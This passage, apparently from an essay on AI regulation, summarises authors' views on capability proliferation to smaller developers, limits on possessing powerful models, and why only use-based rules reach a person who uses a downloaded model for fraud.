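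They admit that they don't have a very good answer to the objection that dangerous abilities will spread to smaller developers, and suggest making critical infrastructure harder to attack. They also doubt that strict limits on possessing powerful models would work without close cooperation between countries, and fear that such limits would harm personal liberty. A rule for companies or models also doesn't reach the person who downloads a model and uses it for fraud. That person is already breaking the law against fraud, and of the three kinds of rule, only a rule about uses applies.
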